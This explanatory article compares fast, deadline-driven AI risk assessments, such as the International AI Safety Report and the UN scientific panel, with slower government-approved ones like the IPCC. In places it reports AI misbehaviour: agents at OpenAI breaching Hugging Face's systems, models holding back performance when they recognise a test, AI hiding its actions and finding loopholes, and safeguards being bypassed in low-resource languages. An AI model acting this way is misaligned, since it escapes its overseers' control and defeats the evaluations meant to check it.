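# Fast and Deliberative Expert Consensus Processes for Assessing Advanced AI Risk

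## Expert assessments of AI risk and the problem of pace

An expert assessment of AI risk is a structured judgment by a group of specialists of what existing evidence shows about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is meant for decision-makers, usually governments. Most assessments concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. The two best known are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the work of a 40-member scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025.

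Experts need months or years to gather evidence, debate it and agree on wording, and the technology changes while they do. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out at the start of that period and the second before its end. A faster process would keep closer to the technology, but it would allow less checking and consultation, and the governments that requested the assessment might trust it less.

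### Why governments want a joint judgment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel explains its purpose by saying that governments are already making consequential decisions under great uncertainty, using sources that change quickly and conflict with one another.

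There is also a diplomatic reason for expert assessments. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop of AI and international relations experts to argue that countries cannot coordinate on AI without a shared scientific picture of the risks. They call such a picture a "necessary precondition" for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, while granting that it does not guarantee cooperation. Progress in three fields cannot establish that a shared picture was necessary, but the effort is justified even if disagreement about the facts is only another source of conflict between countries. Pouget and colleagues also expect AI to be harder than climate change, because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict and touch national strategic interests more closely.

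### How an assessment differs from a study, a poll and a recommendation

An assessment weighs many studies against each other, including those that conflict, whereas a single study produces new evidence on a narrow question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, examined two studies of AI's effect on jobs. One found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. The other, using Danish data, found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. Either study alone would give a government a simple picture, but the Panel compared them and concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It listed the overall effect on labour markets among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence.

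An opinion poll of experts records what each respondent thinks and adds up the answers. Respondents need not give reasons, read each other's evidence or resolve contradictions. Some assessment methods also begin with individual answers and so partly resemble polls, but their organisers then show experts one another's reasoning or score their answers against known facts.

The main AI assessments deliberately avoid recommending policy. The General Assembly asked the Panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that scientists who prescribe action risk their credibility and get drawn into politics. At the launch of its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel presented findings, while UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Experts who recommend nothing can still steer attention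 by their choice of subject. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the first had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

For both bodies, "consensus" means agreement on a broad direction. The Panel claims a "broad consensus" for its *Preliminary Report* and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report has a looser standard still, since its chair has final responsibility and the text need not match any individual contributor's views. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Report, also co-chairs the Panel, and at least two of the Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are Panel members. This overlap makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than agreement between independent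 bodies would be.

### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

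The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term, but its version mentions only the risk of waiting. It says that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late to make them". Anyone who read that sentence alone could take the dilemma as an argument for early action, whereas Bengio and colleagues leave open which mistake is worse.

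The Panel says evidence lags partly because tests of AI models become less useful over time. Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models sometimes memorise test answers that were in their training data. Some can recognise that they are being tested, and could hold back their performance on tests of dangerous abilities. The Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder interactive tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release. This is optimistic, since these measures would shorten the lag but not remove it. The Panel also notes that few organisations have invested enough in such tests and that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their systems.

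Written assessments lag, as does the evidence in them, because each has a cut-off date after which new findings are not added. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which had a cut-off of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the incident. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined in a real system.

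The brief does not refute the February judgment. The incident was stopped, and the Panel defines loss of control more broadly, as any case where people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. But a minister with only the February text in September would have missed the most relevant case.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People who ask for faster assessments can mean a shorter production time, shorter intervals between editions, or less review. These come apart in practice.

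Production time is the time from the start of work to publication. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in the three months after its first meeting, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report took about a year from the start of its planning phase in February 2025.

The assessment cycle is the interval between one full edition and the next, and both bodies have settled on about a year. The Report's team kept to that cycle despite the long production time by starting to plan the second edition almost as soon as the first was out. But in October 2025 its leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change, and they introduced a shorter "Key Update"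 to fill the gap.

The International AI Safety Report gets substantial outside review before publication for an annual document. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to readers from industry and civil society. The UN Panel postponed some of this review, describing its *Preliminary Report* as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. It prioritised speed even more with its September brief, which it released as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. That label refers to editing and does not show how many outside scientists had checked the findings.

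The International AI Safety Report is published on a short cycle, but it takes a long time to produce and is reviewed fairly heavily. The *Preliminary Report* took much less time to produce and left more of the outside scrutiny for later. Calling both "fast" hides these differences, which matter most when judging what was lost by working quickly.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers who study the use of science in government have a standard vocabulary for judging assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that information influences decisions only if its audience finds it good enough in three respects:

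- Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Salience is whether the information bears on a choice the audience actually faces. This includes timing, since information can fail by coming too early or too late.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and procedurally fair, with proper regard for the interests and circumstances of different parties.

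All three are judgments about an assessment, and they vary from person to person. Few officials can check a claim about AI capabilities themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part, which organisation ran the process, and whether it has been right before. Salience also varies. The General Assembly confined the UN Panel to non-military matters, so a defence ministry with questions about autonomous weapons will find little relevant in its reports, however good the science is.

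Cash and colleagues argue that a serious failure on one standard can make an assessment ineffective even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the countries party to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had trouble with legitimacy in its early years because participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

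Improving an AI assessment by one standard can weaken it by another. If government officials help draft it, the experts are more likely to answer useful questions, because officials know which decisions are coming up. This raises salience, and governments that helped write the text may also accept it more readily. But outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science, which lowers credibility. Pouget and colleagues describe this trade-off for AI, adding that officials slow the work down and may dilute its findings, especially where experts have to estimate the likelihood of uncertain futures. As a warning, they cite critics who accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries,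 calls the new UN Panel's balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility a "fragile equilibrium".

The standards do not always conflict. Bringing scientists from poorer countries into an assessment that rich countries dominate can supply missing knowledge, raise more relevant questions and make the process fairer. Cash and colleagues base their argument on earlier research, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, none of which concerns AI. They say they have found no formula for balancing the standards, and they do not identify the thresholds below which an audience stops listening. The three standards therefore work well as a checklist but cannot be used to score an assessment.

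### Four families of process, and the timeline so far

Organisers have four broad ways of getting a joint judgment out of experts.

In a deadline-driven report, a team of experts reviews the evidence and publishes by a date set by a political event such as a summit. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* are both examples.

In a long assessment with government approval, scientists write a large report, then agree on its summary line by line with government delegates. The IPCC is the model for this process, and Pouget and colleagues put its usual cycle at five to seven years.

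In a Delphi process, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them the group's ratings and reasons. The process produces a set of ratings and a measure of how much the experts agree.

In scored or repeated expert judgment, experts give numerical estimates. The organisers combine these estimates by fixed rules and check them against known answers or later events. Some organisers repeat the questions at intervals to see how the estimates change.

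The families can be combined. For example, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition includes forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. However, almost all the public milestones since 2023 have come from deadline-driven reports.

- **November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government commissions a "state of the science" report on advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union.
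- **May 2024:** Bengio's team presents an interim version at the AI Seoul Summit.
- **January 2025:** The team publishes the first full International AI Safety Report, ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit in February.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- **15 October 2025:** The International AI Safety Report team releases its first Key Update, which Bengio calls a "bridge" to the next full edition.
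- **November 2025:** A second Key Update follows, on technical safeguards and risk management, from Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and 68 co-authors.
- **3 February 2026:** The second full edition comes out, in time for India's AI Impact Summit later that month.
- **3 March 2026:** The UN Panel meets for the first time, in New York.
- **1 July 2026:** The UN Panel releases its *Preliminary Report*, five days before governments open the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
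- **21 September 2026:** The UN Panel issues its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.
- **23 September 2026:** Bengio publishes the text of his address to the UN Security Council, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on the dangers of uncontrolled AI agents.

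## The case for reports written to a deadline

A summit opens on schedule whether or not the scientists have finished their report, so supporters of deadline-driven reports want experts to plan their work backwards from that date. They argue that a sound report ministers can read before they decide is worth more than a better one that arrives afterwards, and that the experts can correct any errors in the next edition.

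The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes this case for its own work. In the press release for its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel presents itself as "designed to move with the technology", and Guterres warns leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising". The report adds that AI moves so fast that any snapshot of it "requires a commitment to revision", which makes revision an ordinary part of the method. To show this speed, the Panel notes that electricity took decades to reach most households and the web needed about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The comparison is loose, since 100 million is only a tenth of a billion and wiring a house takes more work than opening a website, but it gives some support to the Panel's conclusion that traditional policymaking has not kept up.

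The value of meeting a deadline depends on what happens on that date. If a minister must sign a regulation in July, a report published in October is useless for that decision, however good it is. Summits rarely involve such decisions. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to seeing the work "showcased" at the India summit. The UN's Global Dialogue, for which the Panel wrote its report, is a forum for discussion. Governments make most of their binding decisions at home, on other dates. A summit does provide an audience of ministers and give busy experts a reason to stop revising, but these benefits justify less haste than an imminent decision would.

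Without a joint assessment, officials would still make decisions, using company safety documents, press coverage and whatever their own staff could piece together. A quick report is worth having if it is better than those sources, even if the same experts could write a better one in five years. A text that dozens of specialists have argued over should usually meet that fairly low standard.

The promise to correct errors later is less reliable, because corrections only help readers who read the next edition and can still undo what they did in response to the last one. A government that overspent on one kind of safety test can cut the budget next year, but a parliament that copied a faulty definition into law will find it much harder to change.

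### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The International AI Safety Report is the longest-running test of the approach, and its team has had a text ready for every summit in the series since Bletchley. According to Bengio and colleagues, world leaders at Bletchley asked for an evidence base to inform critical decisions about general-purpose AI. The next summit, in Seoul, was about six months away, which was too soon for a full assessment, so the team brought an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, about fourteen months after the commission and shortly before the Paris summit. It included a note from Bengio on results that had appeared after the writing ended. The second edition came out a year later, for the summit in New Delhi.

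Publishing an interim version is a simple way to meet an early deadline without presenting the work as complete. The UN Panel did the same two years later.

The second edition took about a year to produce, and roughly half of that went to planning. The planning phase, for which two advisers to the Chair held their posts, ran from February to July 2025. That left roughly half a year for drafting, outside review and production, with a cut-off for new evidence in December and publication at the start of February 2026.

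The team published both Key Updates in that same half-year. The October update covered new AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Each update synthesises existing research, as a full edition does, and the Chair is again responsible for the whole text. The team can work faster because each update covers one subject. It also seems to use fewer outside readers. Apart from advisory groups, the November update thanks three people by name for comments, whereas the full edition lists 71 informal reviewers. The two updates probably saved work on the 2026 edition, since their subjects reappear there as chapters. A third edition on the same cycle would come out in early 2027.

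The series also gives a first indication of how correction works in practice. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition with seven developments since the previous one. They report that AI agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that over a billion people were using conversational AI weekly. So a reader who keeps up with new publications gets newer numbers quickly.

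But all seven items describe changes in the world, and none identifies a mistake in the first edition. Anyone who had relied on a wrong judgment from January 2025 would have to compare the two texts to discover it. Supporters of fast reports promise that mistakes will be corrected, but a list like this one only covers new developments. The promise would be easier to believe if each edition briefly stated which earlier judgments its authors had changed and why, which would take little work.

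### Writers, reviewers and the Chair

A deadline only works if somebody can declare the text finished. For the International AI Safety Report, the writers have that power, and Bengio has the final say.

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 edition. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24, most from universities and policy research organisations. A secretariat of 14 supported the work, with nine from the UK government's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British government holds the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

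Outside specialists check the early drafts, and three wider groups then read the consolidated one.

Governments and international organisations nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues list 29 nominating countries, including China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine but not the United States, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The nominees give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

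The 24 senior advisers are prominent researchers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. Their job is to catch errors of judgment that a specialist working on one chapter might miss.

Readers from industry and civil society make up the rest. They came from eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and about 30 other organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The companies' comments are useful because they know things about their own models that no outsider can check, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. Five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had staff on the writing team.

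The writers then consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". This discretion makes the timetable possible, because no reviewer, company or government nominee can delay publication by refusing to agree. Bengio makes the final decisions and is accountable for the report.

The drawback is that reviewers can't insist on changes. If a senior adviser finds a serious flaw and the writers are unconvinced or out of time, the flaw stays in. The number of reviewers therefore indicates how many chances the writers had to hear of a problem, but not how many problems they fixed. With perhaps six months for everything, the writers must have decided quickly whether to act on some of the comments.

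### Why the 2026 edition covers fewer risks

One way to meet a deadline is to cover less, and Bengio and colleagues restricted the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these already cause documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. The edition sorts them into malicious use (such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy).

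Bengio and colleagues say they made the change after extensive consultation, for two reasons. Uncertainty is especially high at the frontier, so careful analysis adds most there. A narrower report would also complement other assessments, including the one the UN Panel was about to begin. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the 2023 summit singled out risks at the frontier. But the governments also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the declaration would have supported a broader report equally well.

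Neither reason concerns time, though covering fewer subjects must have made the timetable easier to keep. The boundary is also a little arbitrary. It keeps effects on employment but drops effects on the environment, and it is hard to see why employment effects belong more clearly to the frontier.

The UN Panel had not yet met when the second edition appeared, so Bengio and colleagues were leaving subjects to a body that had published nothing. The arrangement has partly worked. The Panel's July report has material on privacy, discrimination and the environment, but Fudan University's commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), lists copyright among the subjects that still need deeper study. Two bodies that divide the field to save time can each assume that the other has covered a subject.

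### The UN Panel's first four months

The Panel had far less time than Bengio's writers, mainly because governments had taken more than two years to create it. As Fudan University recounts, Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and that body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024. Governments accepted the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly established the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March, which left them about four months to work before the Global Dialogue was to open on 6 July.

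The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they serve three-year terms, come from all five of the UN's regional groups and work in fields including core technical AI, its applications, safety, policy and ethics. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

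This spread of disciplines suits the Panel's broad mandate. The General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The members must produce an annual summary report, present it at the Global Dialogue, and add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their first report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to agriculture, jobs, human rights and child safety. Bengio's writers had just cut their scope to keep one report manageable, while the Panel started with a much wider scope and far less time.

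Between 3 March and publication on 1 July, the members, most of whom had other jobs, held one plenary and 60-odd online meetings, or about one meeting every two days. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on substance and to their university only on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office.

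The exclusion of military uses affects not only autonomous weapons but also chemical and biological technologies, whose malicious use the Panel treats as outside its mandate wherever the military domain is involved. It does list the use of such technologies by non-state groups among seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, along with AI's effect on productivity, its environmental footprint and whether governance measures work. Such an admission is easy to write and helps a minister see which questions nobody has answered. It also makes a short timetable less dangerous, because authors who may leave a question open are under less pressure to guess.

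The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* that its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The UN calls that report the Panel's first comprehensive one. The members will have had about ten months since July, which is more than twice as long as they had before but still short for such a wide subject. They serve three-year terms, so the same people should still be on the Panel to correct their own work.

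### Briefs between the annual reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses thematic briefs to respond to events between annual reports. In July, the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects, along with AI in fields such as space, the courts and financial markets, but its first two briefs covered other subjects.

The Panel's first brief was about a breach of Hugging Face's systems. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the breach to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Panel released its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the breach. If it had published only annual reports, governments would have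 waited until May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could write quickly because others had already done the investigating. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and wider research. A fast assessment of this kind needs primary evidence to be available quickly, and the Panel could have produced very little in ten weeks if the companies had disclosed nothing.

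The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its press release that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. This protects the members from political interference and saves weeks, but it also removes a check before publication. The release describes no outside scientific review. It also repeats a sentence within a quotation from Panel member Qinghua Lu, which is harmless in itself but suggests some hurry. The Panel has promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, which would let readers trace changes more easily than they can between editions of an annual report.

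The Panel worked quickly, but its conclusions are careful. It finds that as AI systems become more capable, they can get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that training can produce goals that conflict with human intentions. It also finds that an AI failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern on its own. Members distinguish what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. They give no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but they do not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. They review how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, but make no recommendations.

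The press release is less restrained. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Xinhua's headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), repeats the claim. Still, the brief was well timed. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during that week's General Assembly meetings, compared with three in 2017, though this does not show how many of them had read beyond the headline.

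Criticism came within about two weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel chose a dramatic case and misread it. They say the Panel presents a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight as a new problem of uncontrollable agents. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, even though the Panel notes that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand. In their view, existing liability law gives governments grounds to act without appealing to contested catastrophic scenarios.

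Part of this criticism is unfair. The Panel says in its press release that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and by the critics' own account the brief discusses civil liability and the difficulties of applying it to advanced AI. Their complaint is about proportion, and they may have a point. A security engineer and a liability lawyer reviewing the draft could well have asked for a different balance. Two extra weeks might have been enough for such a review, but the brief would then not have reached the leaders in New York in time.

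The second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, was also due before a summit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that it was released on 22 November, the day before the government of Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Panel concludes that countries do not need to develop frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones for particular tasks, but the results of any of these approaches depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. The Panel adds that data receives the least investment, although it has the highest value for reuse.

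The Panel also says that countries can avoid many AI risks this way, but the published summaries don't support this claim well enough. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), reports that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources. Countries that adapt open models to such languages are especially likely to have this problem, so they might avoid some risks of frontier systems but take on other risks.

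### Three months and a "preliminary" label

The main objection to the Panel's July report is that three months left little time for outside scientists to check it. The members read each other's work, often outside their own specialism, across seven domains and 386 references. Those references include journal articles, but also preprints and posts by AI companies, which may not have been independently reviewed. With so little outside scrutiny, the report's reliability depends heavily on the scrutiny its sources had already received, which varied a great deal.

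Some critics mention haste while objecting to something else. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, calls the report a "citation collage" and mocks its three months of drafting. Its deeper objection is that no report on AI can be politically neutral while a few billionaires own the technology, and more drafting time would not answer that. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asks how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence, which a slower report could also fail to show.

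Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, raises a difficulty that bears on speed. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that broadly "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU's AI Act and finds that the definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who design and develop the systems. He expects policymakers to repeat this omission in their policies, because policymakers everywhere use UN documents as a reference.

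If Salvaggio is right, a later edition will not easily repair the damage. Authors can replace a figure for weekly users without harm, but a definition spreads into laws, standards and contracts whose drafters may never look at the next edition. It would therefore be sensible for anyone working to a deadline to review definitions and categories first and statistics last. Salvaggio's claim is only a prediction, though, and he published it about two weeks after the report came out.

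The Panel answered the charge of haste by calling its report preliminary in the title and presenting it as a baseline for wider consultation and for later briefs and annual reports. The commentators at Fudan University acknowledge that the Panel had only a few months and that data on many questions are insufficient, but they praise the Panel for listing the gaps openly and call the report a starting point that others can expand and revise.

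That is a fair defence of the scientists, but it does not fit as well with how UN officials presented the work. In the July press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, describes the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the Panel had synthesised existing studies and put off much of the outside checking. An organisation should not ask for leniency because a text is preliminary and also tell governments that the matter is settled.

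The label is also a commitment that outsiders can check. By May 2027, the Panel should be able to name the experts it consulted and point to the passages it changed as a result. If it can, publishing a report after three months and a better one ten months later will seem a reasonable trade-off, since governments had something to read in the meantime. But if the second report only adds new material to the first, the wider consultation will have done little to make up for the review that the Panel skipped.

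## The case for long assessments approved by governments

Supporters of long assessments admit that they are slow, but argue that the extra years allow for government approval and extensive outside review, which a hurried report has to do without. Governments that helped choose the questions and approved every sentence of the summary cannot easily disown the findings. A text that hundreds of outside readers have criticised over several rounds, with a written reply to each comment, should contain fewer mistakes.

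The IPCC (2024) describes its approval procedure as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, written to advise the designers of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance, Hughes calls governments "co-producers" of the reports. She argues that officials who comment on drafts learn the science and gain a sense of "ownership" before publication. She also quotes the IPCC's first chairman, who said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments "in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". According to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*, delegates at UN climate negotiations do not usually dispute the approved summaries. A government can still ignore a finding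 it has approved, but it can't easily justify doing so by disputing the finding.

### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC produced its latest completed assessment, the Sixth Assessment Report, between 2015 and 2023. Three working groups each wrote a volume, one on physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis followed. The whole assessment runs to about 8,000 pages.

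The 195 member governments begin by deciding to produce a report, electing the scientists who will lead it and agreeing an outline, so authors write to headings that governments have already settled. For the seventh assessment, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that delegates agreed the three outlines before opening the nomination of authors.

Governments and observer organisations nominate most of the candidates, and the elected scientists choose among them, looking for a spread of disciplines, regions and experience. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC (2024) selected 743 authors and review editors, whom it does not pay, from about 2,827 nominations.

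IPCC authors write a first draft, which any expert may register to review. They revise it and send the second draft, with a first version of the summary for policymakers, to both experts and governments. Governments then comment in writing on the summary once more. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and each chapter's review editors check that the authors have dealt with the substantial ones. When the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.

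The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on its sixth assessment, nearly 280 for each selected author and editor. Around 190,000 concerned drafts sent to outside experts, and fewer than 14,000 came from the final government round. The total measures only effort, since a punctuation correction counts the same as a fatal objection.

In the last step, delegates and authors meet to approve the summary line by line. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that all participating governments must agree to each sentence, while the authors decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct. Governments then "accept" the full report without discussing its wording. "Consensus" here means that governments agree on a text, a much stricter standard than the agreement on broad direction that the AI bodies claim.

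The IPCC's physical science volume, written by 234 authors from 64 countries, took almost four years, although the pandemic forced the authors' later meetings online. The IPCC called for nominations in September 2017, chose the authors in January 2018 and held the approval session in August 2021. The evidence was still fairly recent, because the IPCC admitted papers that journals had accepted as late as one to three months before the final draft.

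IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity and ecosystem services, copied most of the IPCC's design. Its governments also help define the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, but the Council on Foreign Relations puts the IPBES assessment cycle at three years, compared with six or seven for the IPCC. About 145 authors worked for three years on the 2019 IPBES global assessment. Line-by-line approval therefore does not require a seven-year cycle. Much of the IPCC's extra time goes into producing three large volumes and then a synthesis of them.

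### What governments change

Critics suspect that delegates use the approval session to water down the science. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final text for eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew longer, by 17% to 53%. For one summary, on impacts and adaptation, the paper also classified all 886 changes. The summary's writers made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session more often added policy relevance or further examples.

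This is reassuring, but one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced that summary, and the team relied on its own knowledge of why each change happened. The word counts don't depend on anyone's judgement, though, and they also show where approval failed. The fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions had its section on international cooperation cut from 677 words to 233, and it lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income.

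Scientists can also win such arguments. In 2013, delegates from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the "carbon budget", the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. According to *Changing climate change*, the scientists had heard of the opposition in advance and had prepared careful support for each sentence of the chapter it came from. The carbon budget was among the last things the delegates approved, but Mach and colleagues found that the passage on it grew from 145 words to 275.

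The rules let authors refuse a sentence in the summary that contradicts the evidence, but a government can still keep a true sentence out. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change in 2023, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. Such omissions matter because, as *The Politics of Approval* points out, ministers' speeches and news coverage repeat sentences from the summary. An AI assessment would have a similar weakness. For example, two governments might strike out a chart comparing the safety records of American and Chinese developers.

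Participation is also uneven, which weakens the claim of shared ownership. Hughes reports that about 120 governments attend plenary sessions but only around 40 participate actively. Sessions often overrun, and some delegates from poorer countries have had to leave before the end. However, *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026), a text analysis of debates on carbon management and nature-based solutions, found that governments' engagement varied by topic, so the same few large delegations do not dominate every debate.

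### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors must also say how sure they are, in a fixed vocabulary known as calibrated language. It has two scales. The likelihood scale attaches a probability range to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
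| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors choose the narrowest term they can defend.

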